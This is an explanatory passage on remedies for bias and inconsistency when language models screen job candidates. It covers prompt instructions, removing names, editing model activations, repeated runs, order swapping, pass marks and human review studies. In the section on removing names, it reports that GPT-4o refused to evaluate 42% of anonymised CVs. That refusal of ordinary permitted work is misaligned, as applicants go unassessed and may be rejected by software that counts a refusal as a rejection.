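An employer can try to reduce bias by adding an instruction to the prompt, removing details from the candidate's file or altering the model. To reduce inconsistency, it can ask the same question several times, change the order of the candidates and set a separate pass mark for each model. Researchers have tested all of these methods except separate pass marks, although most tests of repetition and order had models judge texts rather than people.

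### Telling the model not to discriminate

The easiest remedy is to add instructions to the prompt. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four versions. The first reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. The second forbade discrimination both for and against disadvantaged groups and warned of legal trouble. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a three-paragraph statement of fairness principles. The researchers gave seven models more than 100 real IT CVs under the names of Black and White men and women, and asked for a yes or no decision on whether to interview each candidate.

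With a bare prompt, the instructions seemed to work. Averaged over the four versions, the race gap was below two percentage points in every model, though GPT-4o still favoured women by nearly four. The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. The race gap rose to between 6.6 and 8.9 points in the three commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) and to as much as 11.6 points in the open-weight ones. On average, each of the seven models favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

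No instruction wording was reliably the best. Mistral Small 24B had a race gap of 4.1 points with the instruction that forbade discrimination in both directions and 14.9 points with the one about hidden assumptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 10.8 points with the first instruction and 5.4 with the second. Asking Gemini to reason before answering almost eliminated its race gap, but the gap was about seven points when the prompt also told it to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. Under that rule and one of the instructions, GPT-4o accepted 12.6% of Black candidates and 6.3% of White ones. Race and sex never appeared in the stated reasons that the researchers checked.

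The commercial models' gaps stayed about the same size when Karvonen and Marks deleted the language about diversity taken from Meta's careers page. That language could have prompted the models to favour certain groups, as the inclusive job advertisements may have done in Kitahara and Yamaguchi's experiment. A description of Palantir, a software company, also produced gaps in the same direction.

The acceptance rates suggest a simpler explanation for part of the change. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates with the bare prompt, which left few borderline cases where a name could change the decision. With Meta's description, it accepted 40%. The instructions may never have removed the preference, and the high acceptance rate may have hidden it. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because every prompt contained one of the four instructions. Either way, an employer learns little from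 testing an instruction on a shortened prompt. A useful test would use the full prompt and the selection rate the employer intends to use.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Gao and colleagues found no significant gap in GPT-5.4-mini, and Vohra and Ravikiran found none in five models from 2026, but neither team varied how much information about the company they put in the prompt.

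In a later study from Japan, *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) compared two remedies, one of them an instruction, on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had Claude rewrite 60 American CVs in the standard Japanese format, then made 24 versions of each, using 12 men's and 12 women's first names with the same surname. The models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse. Women scored 0.16 points higher on average.

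The instruction told the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely and not to infer one from the other. The gap shrank by an estimated 0.02 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval includes reductions of up to 0.07 points, or about two-fifths of the gap, so the instruction may have helped a little. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording.

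Asking for reasons is no more dependable. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested both a fairness statement and a request for reasons on models from 2023 and 2024. Neither consistently reduced the differences between men and women. The request for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, so an employer who added it for transparency could end up with a much shorter shortlist. Their measure of bias was based on p-values, which depend on sample size as well as the size of a gap, so it is a poor guide to how much either remedy changed the gap. *Small Changes, Big Impact* more directly measured the difference in success between the best- and worst-treated groups. Asking 18 models for a short explanation slightly increased that difference on average, from 6.5 to 7.2 points when the models compared two CVs, though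 it fell for some models and rose for others.

### Removing names and other clues

An employer that can't trust a model to ignore names can remove them. The second remedy in the Japanese study was a program that replaced candidates' names with a neutral marker. It replaced every name, and the advantage for women almost disappeared.

This was inevitable because the men's and women's files differed only in the first name, so removing it made each pair identical. The result confirms that the name caused the gap, but it doesn't show that deleting names would work on real CVs, which contain other clues to gender. The test also happened to measure run-to-run variation. Even at a temperature of zero, the models scored the two files differently in about 17% of these identical pairs. The differences had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, more than three times women's average advantage when names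 were included.

The program unexpectedly led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the files without names. Hoffstedde and colleagues attribute this to a clash between the marker and the model's safety filter. An employer whose software treats a refusal as a rejection would turn those applicants down without assessing them.

The labels that replace names can also affect a model's choice. When Rozado changed all the men's names to "Candidate A" and all the women's to "Candidate B", several models slightly preferred Candidate A. Without the later test with balanced labels, this result would have looked like a preference for men. Random codes would probably be safer than letters that suggest a ranking.

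A CV without a name can still reveal the applicant's race through the college it mentions. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their CVs and added a line saying that the applicant was active in a college's alumni technology network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly White (Georgetown or Emory). In the four open-weight models, applicants from the historically Black colleges had an average advantage of 2.3 to 7.6 points. Colleges differ in more than race, so this gap alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Stronger evidence is that the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which they had located using other texts.

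*Small Changes, Big Impact* also measured how much its anonymised CVs for jobs in Singapore revealed about candidates' ethnicity and sex. The researchers asked models to guess both from the languages, activities, voluntary work and hobbies added to each CV. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored at least 0.925 for ethnicity and 0.911 for sex. Languages revealed ethnicity, and without them Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. The models could infer sex from the combination of activities, voluntary work and hobbies. Human volunteers guessed about as well, so giving the anonymised CVs to a person wouldn't hide these details either.

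The models ranked CVs with details typical of Chinese and White men highest, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women near the bottom. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so real CVs should usually reveal less about ethnicity and gender. Relevance to the job probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. In a separate check, the CVs differed only in the stated language and none of the advertisements required a particular language, but all four models tested still chose the version associated with Chinese candidates most often.

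Removing every possible clue would remove much of the CV. A clinic with Tamil-speaking patients needs to know who speaks Tamil, and the name of a college may help show that a candidate has a required qualification. A more practical rule is to send the model only the parts of the file that the rubric uses. The prompt could then leave out the backend engineer's hobbies and alumni network, but it would still have to include the work history and any clues it contains.

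### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried leaving the clues in the file and changing how the model processes them. A model works through text in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, it represents every fragment of the text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. If files with Black-coded names tend to produce different activations from files with White-coded names, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a direction that represents race.

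To find that direction, the researchers ran short invented case descriptions through the model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They adjusted the result so that numbers which always vary a lot would not dominate, and scaled it to a length of one. Call this direction u. The projection of an activation v onto u, written v·u, measures how far v lies along it. To calculate it, multiply each number in v by the matching number in u and add up the results. The researchers then found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average projections, and replaced every activation with

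v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose the average projection is 3 for one group and −1 for the other, so the midpoint b is 1. An activation v with a projection of 3 becomes v − (3 − 1)u, or v − 2u, which has a projection of 1. An activation with a projection of −1 becomes v + 2u, which also has a projection of 1. Everything at right angles to the direction associated with race is unchanged. The researchers made this edit for race and for sex, at every layer and for every fragment of text.

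The table shows race gaps in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions, for the prompt with Meta's description. A plus sign means the gap favours Black candidates. The last column gives the change in the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Model | Gap before edit | Gap after edit | Accepted before | Accepted after | Change in exam score |
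|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 | −0.6 | 40% | 33% | −0.1 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | +2.1 | −0.5 | 80% | 79% | −0.5 points |
| Gemma-3 27B | +3.8 | +0.5 | 83% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | +10.3 | +0.2 | 54% | 67% | −3.7 points |

In every setting tested, including the college line and the top 10% rule, the average gaps after the edit were below 2.5 points. The edit worked on real CVs even though the directions came from invented texts of a different kind. According to Karvonen and Marks, an earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) roughly halved the bias in two smaller models but carried over poorly to prompts with a different layout.

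Some instructions produced larger gaps than the averages. With one instruction, the edited Gemma-3 12B still accepted women 5.4 points more often than men. With another, it favoured applicants from the mostly White colleges by 4.5 points, reversing the original gap.

The edit also changed acceptance rates. In Mistral, it lowered the rate for Black candidates to about that of White candidates. In Gemma-3 12B, it raised both groups to 67%, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that alone is unlikely to lift both groups above the favoured group's earlier rate. The edit seems to have made this model more lenient in general. Nobody tested whether the edited models still picked the better-qualified candidates, and an exam on academic subjects is a poor substitute for such a test. An employer would need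 to run that test and then reset the pass mark.

The remedy also requires access to the model's internal calculations. An employer can get this by running an open-weight model on its own or rented computers. With GPT-4o or Claude, which customers reach over the internet, only the provider could make the edit. A provider or an auditor with access could also use such directions to test a model for bias. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) describes one such test, which pushes the activations along a demographic direction and counts how many credit decisions change.

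An edit removes only the directions that someone has looked for. Disability is an obvious omission, because *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* found that instruction-trained models selected disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. Suppressing disability in the same way might not be desirable, because a fair employer sometimes has to take it into account, for example by recognising that treatment explains a year without work.

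Developers may be able to address the problem earlier, in training. The same researchers examined the safety-related training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose training data are public. Examples that argued for a group's equal standing were 34% less common for disability than for gender, and 40% less common than for race. Adding more such examples about disability could plausibly help, but this is untested.

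An employer that trains its own scoring model can try to keep it from learning the bias in past decisions. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, tried this with two older and much smaller language models, using invented profiles in which women's scores were artificially low. One method found and deleted words that were clues to sex, then retrained the model. The other trained the scorer so that a second network could not work out a candidate's sex from the scorer's internal numbers. Peña and colleagues report that the scorers no longer reproduced the bias. They knew what the unbiased scores should have been, but an employer with real hiring records would not.

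### Asking several times

None of these remedies deals with a model that gives the same person different verdicts. The obvious response is to ask more than once and take the majority. Suppose a model shortlists an applicant in nine runs out of ten, so that each run has a 10% chance of a stray rejection. If the employer runs the model five times and the runs are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of the five are stray:

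10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

Taking the majority verdict from five runs reduces a 10% risk of a stray verdict to about 0.9%. It helps least with applicants whose verdicts vary most from run to run. A 40% risk falls only to 32%, and if the model shortlists someone half the time, the majority of five runs will also shortlist them half the time.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured this by having two OpenAI models choose the better of two texts 50 times for each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of a task's runs disagreed with its most common verdict. It took a majority vote of 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict about 95% of the time. Three runs would have been enough if every task had had that average rate of disagreement, but the models never changed their verdict on about a third of the tasks and split almost evenly on others. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar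 quality, so ordinary cases should need fewer runs. Repeated runs are still needed at a temperature of zero, because *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that some verdicts changed even when both the temperature and the model version were fixed.

Looking at how the votes split is more useful. An employer could accept verdicts of 5–0 and 4–1 and send every 3–2 split for a fuller assessment. An applicant with a 50% chance of a favourable verdict on each run would then get that assessment 62.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for an applicant with a 90% chance. Most of the extra work would go to applicants whose verdicts vary a lot between runs.

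Voting can also make bias worse. Suppose a name raises a borderline applicant's chance of a favorable result on each run from 50% to 55%. If the majority of five runs decides, that chance becomes 59%, so the advantage grows from five percentage points to nine. Voting reduces random variation, which in close cases is part of what keeps a small preference from deciding the outcome.

### Trying both orders

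The same thing happens with position effects. Suppose a model choosing between two equally good candidates picks the one listed second 80% of the time. If the employer repeats the question five times in the same order, the second candidate wins a majority of the votes 94% of the time. The votes will look nearly unanimous, even though the result depends almost entirely on the order.

The employer can correct for order effects by asking the question with the candidates in both orders, ideally several times each. If the same candidate wins in both orders, the employer can accept the result. If the winner changes with the order, the answers don't favor either candidate, and the employer should treat them as tied.

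The number of ties this produces depends on the model. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of 1,120 pairs of texts. The verdict failed to reverse in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a small Qwen model and 76% for Llama 3 8B. An employer using Llama 3 8B would have few usable comparisons. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a similar spread among more recent models comparing summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second in both orders 794 times, and whichever came first once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 68 and 38.

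A list of four candidates has 24 possible orders, but four are enough to put each candidate in every position once. The employer can produce these four by moving the first name to the end of the list after each run. This balances the candidates' positions, but not which candidates appear next to each other.

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested whether varying the order of the options on a marking scale helps more than repetition alone. Six open-weight models marked texts on a five-point scale, and the order in which the prompt listed the five options affected the mark. They compared ten runs in one fixed order with ten runs in different orders. Varying the order significantly improved agreement with human markers in eight of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and never significantly reduced it. The improvement was largest for the models most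 affected by the order.

Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement that ten gave, and five gave about 85%. Three to five random orders would therefore be a reasonable start for an interview rubric, although the gain might differ for judgements of people.

### Setting the pass mark for each model

Repetition and reordering do not correct a model that marks everyone too harshly. In the Japanese study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 3.8 out of 10, while the other four models averaged between 6.5 and 7.0 on the same CVs, so no single pass mark would suit all five.

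Combining several models can reduce the effect of any one model's harshness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) proposes having each model judge an equal share of the cases, so that harsh and lenient scores cancel out in the overall average. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing AI systems over many test questions, but it would be unfair to applicants, because each person's result would depend on which model judged them. For decisions about people, every model on the panel has to score every applicant. Even then, a panel can't remove a leaning that all its models share, such as the ten models' common treatment of employment gaps.

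An employer that uses one model can calibrate it on past applications for the same kind of job. Trained staff decide which applications in a sample should pass. The employer then runs the model on that sample with the full prompt and picks the pass mark that best reproduces the staff's decisions. The employer should check this pass mark on a second sample that staff have judged, because a pass mark chosen to fit one sample will look better on that sample than on new applicants. The employer should repeat the process whenever the provider updates the model or someone changes the prompt, since either can change which pass mark works best.

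A quicker method is to keep the pass rate constant. If the old model passed 30 of 100 reference CVs, the employer sets the new pass mark at the score the new model gives its 30th-ranked CV. This keeps the number of interviews steady but can change who gets them, as Gao and Jiang's comparison of two screening procedures showed. Before switching, the employer should therefore read the files on which the two models disagree.

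These measures work only if the employer also prevents applicants and unauthorised staff from changing the prompt, the rubric or the pass mark.

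## What human reviewers add and miss

An employer can rely on human review, in which a person accepts, changes or rejects the model's verdict before it takes effect. Suppose the model rejects a backend engineer because it finds no automated testing in the CV, when the engineer did that work but described it in unusual terms. The reviewer has to read the CV to catch the mistake, because the score and stated reasons won't reveal it. The reviewer also has to know enough about software to recognise the description, and has to assess the candidate independently, not just check whether the model's reasons sound sensible. This takes time, and the mistake will stand unless the reviewer has the authority to reverse the rejection.

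Bias is harder to notice than a misread CV because each biased verdict can look reasonable on its own. Even a well-trained reviewer with plenty of time could miss it when checking files one at a time.

### How recruiters describe their control

The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed mostly felt in control, but some described errors that a final check would not catch. One director's team had ranked candidates against a rubric that AI had written and nobody had checked. Its seventh item did not belong, and the interviewers hadn't asked candidates about it. Comparing the rankings with the rubric would not have revealed the mistake, because the rubric itself was wrong.

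Some recruiters also doubted their own skills. One used AI to write screening questions about unfamiliar technology and compared herself to someone reading from a prompter. A recruiter who can't judge the answers to her own questions has little basis for overruling a model's score. A junior recruiter was trying to become less dependent on ChatGPT in case she ever had to work without it. Not all of the recruiters chose to use AI. One said her company was asking staff to use it, and another said that using AI to be more productive would be a corporate goal for the following year.

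Several recruiters no longer trusted CVs because they suspected that applicants had used AI to match them to the advertisement. They treated a perfect match as a warning sign, and some relied instead on "gut instinct" or their sense of who would fit the company's culture. Surati and colleagues warn that this could increase bias. It also makes the recruiter's main contribution the part of the decision that is hardest for others to check.

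These are recruiters' own accounts, so they can't show whether AI changed who got a job. To measure that, researchers have to control what the AI recommends.

### Choosing three candidates out of five

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked people recruited online to choose candidates for 16 occupations. Eight paid $110,000 to $135,000 a year, such as construction manager, and eight paid $30,000 to $35,000, such as housekeeper. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three people to interview. Four candidates were similarly qualified men, of whom two were White and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate's experience was in a different occupation.

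Anyone who avoided the fifth candidate therefore had to choose two men from one group and one from the other. The researchers measured how often White candidates were in the majority. Names and details such as holding office in a Black student association signalled race.

Each participant first chose without advice, then completed three more scenarios with recommendations that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had set in advance. Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group, while severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. For moderate bias, the researchers copied the rate at which three real CV-search models had preferred White candidates, or reversed that preference. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 scenarios.

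| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice favoured White men | Well-paid jobs: participants did | Low-paid jobs: advice favoured White men | Low-paid jobs: participants did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against White men | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
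| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants' choices were roughly even with no advice or neutral advice, and did not differ significantly between those two conditions. When the advice was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates at about the same rate as the advice did. They resisted severe bias a little, but still followed it about 90% of the time for well-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones.

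Doubting the recommendations did little to protect participants from bias. When severely biased advice favoured non-White candidates for well-paid jobs, participants who rated the recommendations as poor were still 45% less likely to choose mostly White candidates than without advice. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

It was reasonable for each participant to follow the advice, because the four main candidates were about equally good, time was short, and a recommendation was as fair a way as any to break the tie. The experiment shows that reviewers give little protection against biased advice when candidates are close, which is also when a name is most likely to change a model's recommendation. It doesn't show that people would reject a clearly better candidate because an AI told them to.

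In 345 of the original 2,300 scenarios (15%), participants chose the unqualified fifth candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded these scenarios as failures of attention, so the results in the table describe people who were paying attention, which real reviewers don't always do. They also excluded another 429 scenarios because of an error in the neutral and moderate recommendations.

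The researchers also tested a possible remedy, the implicit association test. It measures how quickly people pair racial groups with words or pictures suggesting high or low status, and some employers use similar tests in bias training. Taking the test before choosing candidates, instead of afterwards, was associated with a shift of about 13% towards candidates who did not fit the racial stereotype for the job. For example, participants chose Black men more often for well-paid jobs. Task order had a significant effect overall, but none of the comparisons between specific groups was significant. The researchers also report no significant link between this effect and the kind of advice, so the test may have changed whom people preferred without making them more sceptical of AI.

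The participants earned a flat $8.65, would never work with the people they chose, and mostly had little hiring experience. Those with more experience followed the advice no less, but the measure of experience was rough, a self-rating on a three-point scale. The biases were also far larger than the race gaps of zero to three percentage points that Gao and colleagues found in chat models. The experiment is better evidence of how readily reviewers adopt a bias from advice than of how large the effect would be in a real company.

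### Recruiters searching a real database

Evidence from working recruiters is more encouraging. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, a Danish job portal and recruitment agency where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software showed a recruiter 100 recommended candidates. The recruiter could look through them or go straight to searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters who looked at the recommendations usually searched the database too. They then contacted the candidates they thought suitable, about 23 per vacancy on average.

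The recommender was a cross-encoder, a program that reads a job advertisement and a CV together and scores how well they match. Such programs are often built on small language models, but this one writes no text and gives no reasons, unlike the chat models that returned most of the verdicts described so far.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the share of available men they contacted, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. Recruiters who used the recommender's suggestions produced the most balanced lists, with a ratio of 0.85, compared with 0.81 for recruiters who skipped them and 0.70 for the recommender's top suggestions.

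That doesn't prove that the recommendations helped. Recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to look at them, often according to its industry and difficulty, so they may have used them more for jobs where suitable women were easier to find. The recommender's own lists suggest that they did. Its top suggestions had a ratio of 0.710 for vacancies where recruiters looked and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 for those where they didn't. No recruiter chose those suggestions, so the gap of about 0.03 comes from the vacancies. That is most of the 0.041 difference between recruiters with and without recommendations. (The paper's text gives the difference as 0.063, but its averages are 0.854 and 0.813.)

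Comparing candidates for the same vacancies avoids this problem. In vacancies where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the ratio was 0.710 for the top suggestions, 0.791 for the recommended candidates they contacted, and 0.876 for the candidates they found afterwards through their own searches. The recruiters therefore produced more balanced lists than the software would have alone, both by selecting from its suggestions and by looking elsewhere.

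More balanced lists are not necessarily better. The main measure compares recruiters' choices with everyone whose CV was available, including people who did unrelated work. If the agency had many vacancies for electricians, most of the suitable candidates would be men, and the ratio would fall even if recruiters were fair. But the mix of jobs can't explain the whole imbalance, because recruiters contacted women at a lower rate than men within 85% of the job categories. The more balanced lists did not get fewer positive replies from candidates, so there was no sign that the candidates on them were less suitable.

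Several differences could explain why these recruiters corrected the software and the online participants mostly followed it. The recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and could look for alternatives, while the participants had only five CVs and four minutes. Real candidates differ in quality, which gives a recruiter reason to disagree with a recommendation. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and sex, whereas the experiment made race conspicuous. The Jobindex study also concerned sex rather than race.

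The results also conflict less than they seem to. Recruiters' choices from the recommended list were less balanced than those from their own searches, so a biased list may still have influenced whom they contacted. They could add people the recommender had ranked too low only because they could also search elsewhere. If an employer shows reviewers only the model's shortlist, they can't add those people.

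### A warning that did not help

Professionals do not always follow advice closely, but this doesn't necessarily protect applicants. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how well one person they chose had done the sums or how much that person had repaid.

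About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. The rest had advice from either a "fair" system, which ignored sex and nationality, or a "generic" one, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The systems were not language models but random forests, which combine the results of many simple decision trees. Both systems graded each applicant overall and on every characteristic, so users of the generic system could see it awarding points for being a man. The researchers also warned these users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

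The professionals were just as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system, but they favoured men when they used the generic one. The generic system also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair system did not remove bias by nationality.

Yet the professionals did not follow either system closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. They ignored much of the useful information in the grades but still picked up some of the bias. Their own preferences about sex and nationality influenced their choices roughly as much with AI as without it.

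Compliance was lower than in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, probably because these applicants differed in income, education and interview score, which gave the professionals their own reasons for choosing between them. In both experiments, the advice moved choices in the direction of its bias.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. A manager who overrules the model more often for men than for women could then see this pattern in the totals, though it can't be seen in any single file.

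### Whether explanations make reviewers more careful

Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing, even though they should help reviewers notice mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made people rely more on AI predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. People who saw only the prediction were already fairly good at telling right predictions from wrong ones. Persuasive explanations also made decision times longer and more variable, so reviewers could spend more time on each file without making more accurate decisions.

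*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When the AI's answer was wrong, people rejected it and found the right answer 47.5% of the time with an explanation, compared with 27.5% when they saw only the AI's answer. They also accepted correct answers more often with an explanation, so their overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%.

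The kind of task may explain the difference. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can follow the explanation and find the step that fails. Similarly, a reviewer can check whether a CV mentions a licence. But if the model's explanation is that a candidate "lacks leadership potential", the reviewer has no step to check, and the explanation may only make the verdict sound better supported. Even a true explanation can omit the factor that changed the verdict.

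*Is That Clear?* (2026) describes research in which sources helped people reject incorrect answers from language models, while explanations increased their reliance on the models. Showing reviewers where the evidence is should therefore help more than a longer argument. For a CV, this means quoting the relevant line, as Alsayed's procedure did, though a quotation can't show the reviewer evidence that the model missed.

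Better models may also make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers describe an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) in which experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with a better AI. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". If a model is right 99 times in 100, a reviewer has little reason to check the next file closely, even though the model could be wrong about it.

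### Using the model as a second reader

A person can also judge first, with the model giving a second opinion. In *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?*, Botelho and colleagues tested whether GPT would correct biased human judgements of start-up pitches. They first tested the model's own bias, using about 26,000 evaluations in which identical pitches had different founders' names. GPT did not systematically give lower scores to founders from underrepresented minorities. It avoided ranking these founders last, but they were no more likely to win.

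The researchers then gave GPT the pitches together with comments that imitated a biased human evaluator. GPT corrected open prejudice about the founder's identity more readily than bias presented as a neutral business criticism, but its corrections were limited even for open prejudice. For example, one evaluator might write that women can't run technology companies, and another that a female founder "may struggle to scale the business". Both may be marking her down because she is a woman, but only the first comment gives the model an obvious reason to object.

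That limits the value of a second opinion, since few managers put open prejudice in writing. The human comments were simulated, so the experiment can't show how often the model would correct real managers. It does suggest having the model judge the original pitch or CV without seeing what the human thought of it.

Virginia Tech, a large US public university, uses AI as a second reader for application essays. Fortune (2025) reports that each applicant writes four short-answer essays, and that two people used to score each one. For the 2025–26 admissions round, one person and one AI model score each essay on a 12-point scale, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points (Virginia Tech, *FAQs*, 2025). Previously, a third person read an essay only when the two human scores differed by more than four points. Admissions staff still make the final decisions, and the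 university describes the AI's role as confirming the human score.

The university told Fortune that the system saves at least 8,000 hours. With 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, that is about eight minutes per application, or about two minutes for each essay that a second person no longer has to read. A person still reads every essay, which makes the arrangement much safer than having staff read only the essays the AI scores highly.

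The main weakness of this check is that it stops when the reader and the model agree. The university trained the model on past applicants' essays and its scoring rubric. If past readers undervalued a certain style of writing and the model learned to do the same, today's reader and the model could both give the essay a low score, and no second reader would review it. A reader who took exactly two points off every essay in that style would also never trigger a second reading, even if the model scored them all correctly. The published rules don't specify whether the reader scores each essay before seeing the AI's score. If the reader saw the AI's score first, agreement would be much weaker evidence that the score was right.

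### Deciding who judges first

Showing the model's verdict first takes the least reviewer time, because reviewers can skim the files or skip those with low scores, but it also gives the verdict the most influence. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) describes a general test of this effect, called anchoring, in which 312 online participants estimated quantities after seeing a possibly misleading figure. Their estimates moved about 51% of the way from that figure to the true value when the figure came before the relevant information, and 68% when it came afterwards. The test did not involve judging people, but a score at the top of a CV could have the same effect.

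AI advice also discourages people from admitting uncertainty. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people withheld judgement 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, people with advice withheld judgement 7% of the time and were more likely to overrule the AI. In hiring, a reviewer who sees a confident score first may never conclude "I can't tell from this CV", which is often correct and a good reason to hold a short interview.

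An employer can avoid this by having the reviewer record a verdict before seeing the model's. Surati and colleagues suggest that recruiters also write down the reasons for their instincts at that stage. According to *Is That Clear?*, measures that make people deliberate can reduce overreliance, although users tend to like them less. The reviewer has to read every file, so this saves little time, but the employer gets a record of how often the model changes reviewers' minds and in which direction.

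People who judge a case before seeing advice can still be swayed by it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already made their own estimates from tissue samples moved about halfway towards the AI's figure, and the effect was stronger under time pressure. They moved towards the AI's figure whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse, though moving halfway is sensible if both estimates are equally good.

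Under independent rating, the human and the model each judge an applicant without seeing the other's verdict, and a second person settles disagreements. Suppose each of the three would wrongly reject ten of every 100 good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, the human and the model will both reject one good applicant and disagree on 18. The second person will wrongly reject about two of those 18, so about three good applicants will be rejected in total.

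If the human instead sees the model's verdict first and accepts nine in ten of its wrong rejections, at least nine good applicants are rejected. The human's opinion is no longer independent, even though the people and the software are no worse than before.

Independent rating also works less well if the human and the model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the human also makes half of the model's wrong rejections. They then both reject five good applicants and disagree about ten others, and the second person wrongly rejects one of those ten. In total, six good applicants are rejected, twice as many as before, and fewer disagreements reach the second person. A low rate of disagreement can therefore mean either that the human and the model are both accurate or that they share a bias.

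Random re-review can help tell these apart. The employer picks files at random, including ones on which the human and the model agreed, and gives them to an experienced person who doesn't know the earlier verdicts. None of the experiments described here tested this method. If the employer has rejected 9,900 applicants, 2% of them wrongly, a random sample of 200 would contain four wrong rejections on average and have a 98% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰).

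A sample of two hundred files can show that good applicants are being wrongly rejected, but it is too small to measure the rate precisely or compare small groups. The second reviewer needs to use the employer's rubric, or the results will mostly reflect differences in taste. Re-review helps only the applicants in the sample, so an employer that finds several wrong rejections should reopen the other rejected files, starting with those that resemble the ones it got wrong.

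## How an audit is designed and what it can certify

In an audit, someone examines many of a system's verdicts together to find out whether it treats men and women alike, or gives the same engineer the same verdict twice. Re-reading 200 rejected files can reveal mistakes in them, but it isn't enough to answer those questions. People use the word "audit" for three different exercises.

| What the auditor examines | Data needed | Faults it can find | Faults it can miss |
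|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes among real applicants | Every verdict, with each applicant's sex, race or other group | Groups with different selection rates, whatever the cause | Unequal treatment that cancels out, and the reason for any gap |
| Responses to constructed files | Access to the working system, and matched files | Verdicts that change with a name, a position, a format or a rerun | The effect of any detail that nobody varied |
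| Records and procedures | Prompts, rubrics, pass marks, change logs, reviewers' decisions, complaints | Criteria that nobody approved, unrecorded changes, reviewers who never overrule the model | Bias in a well-documented system |

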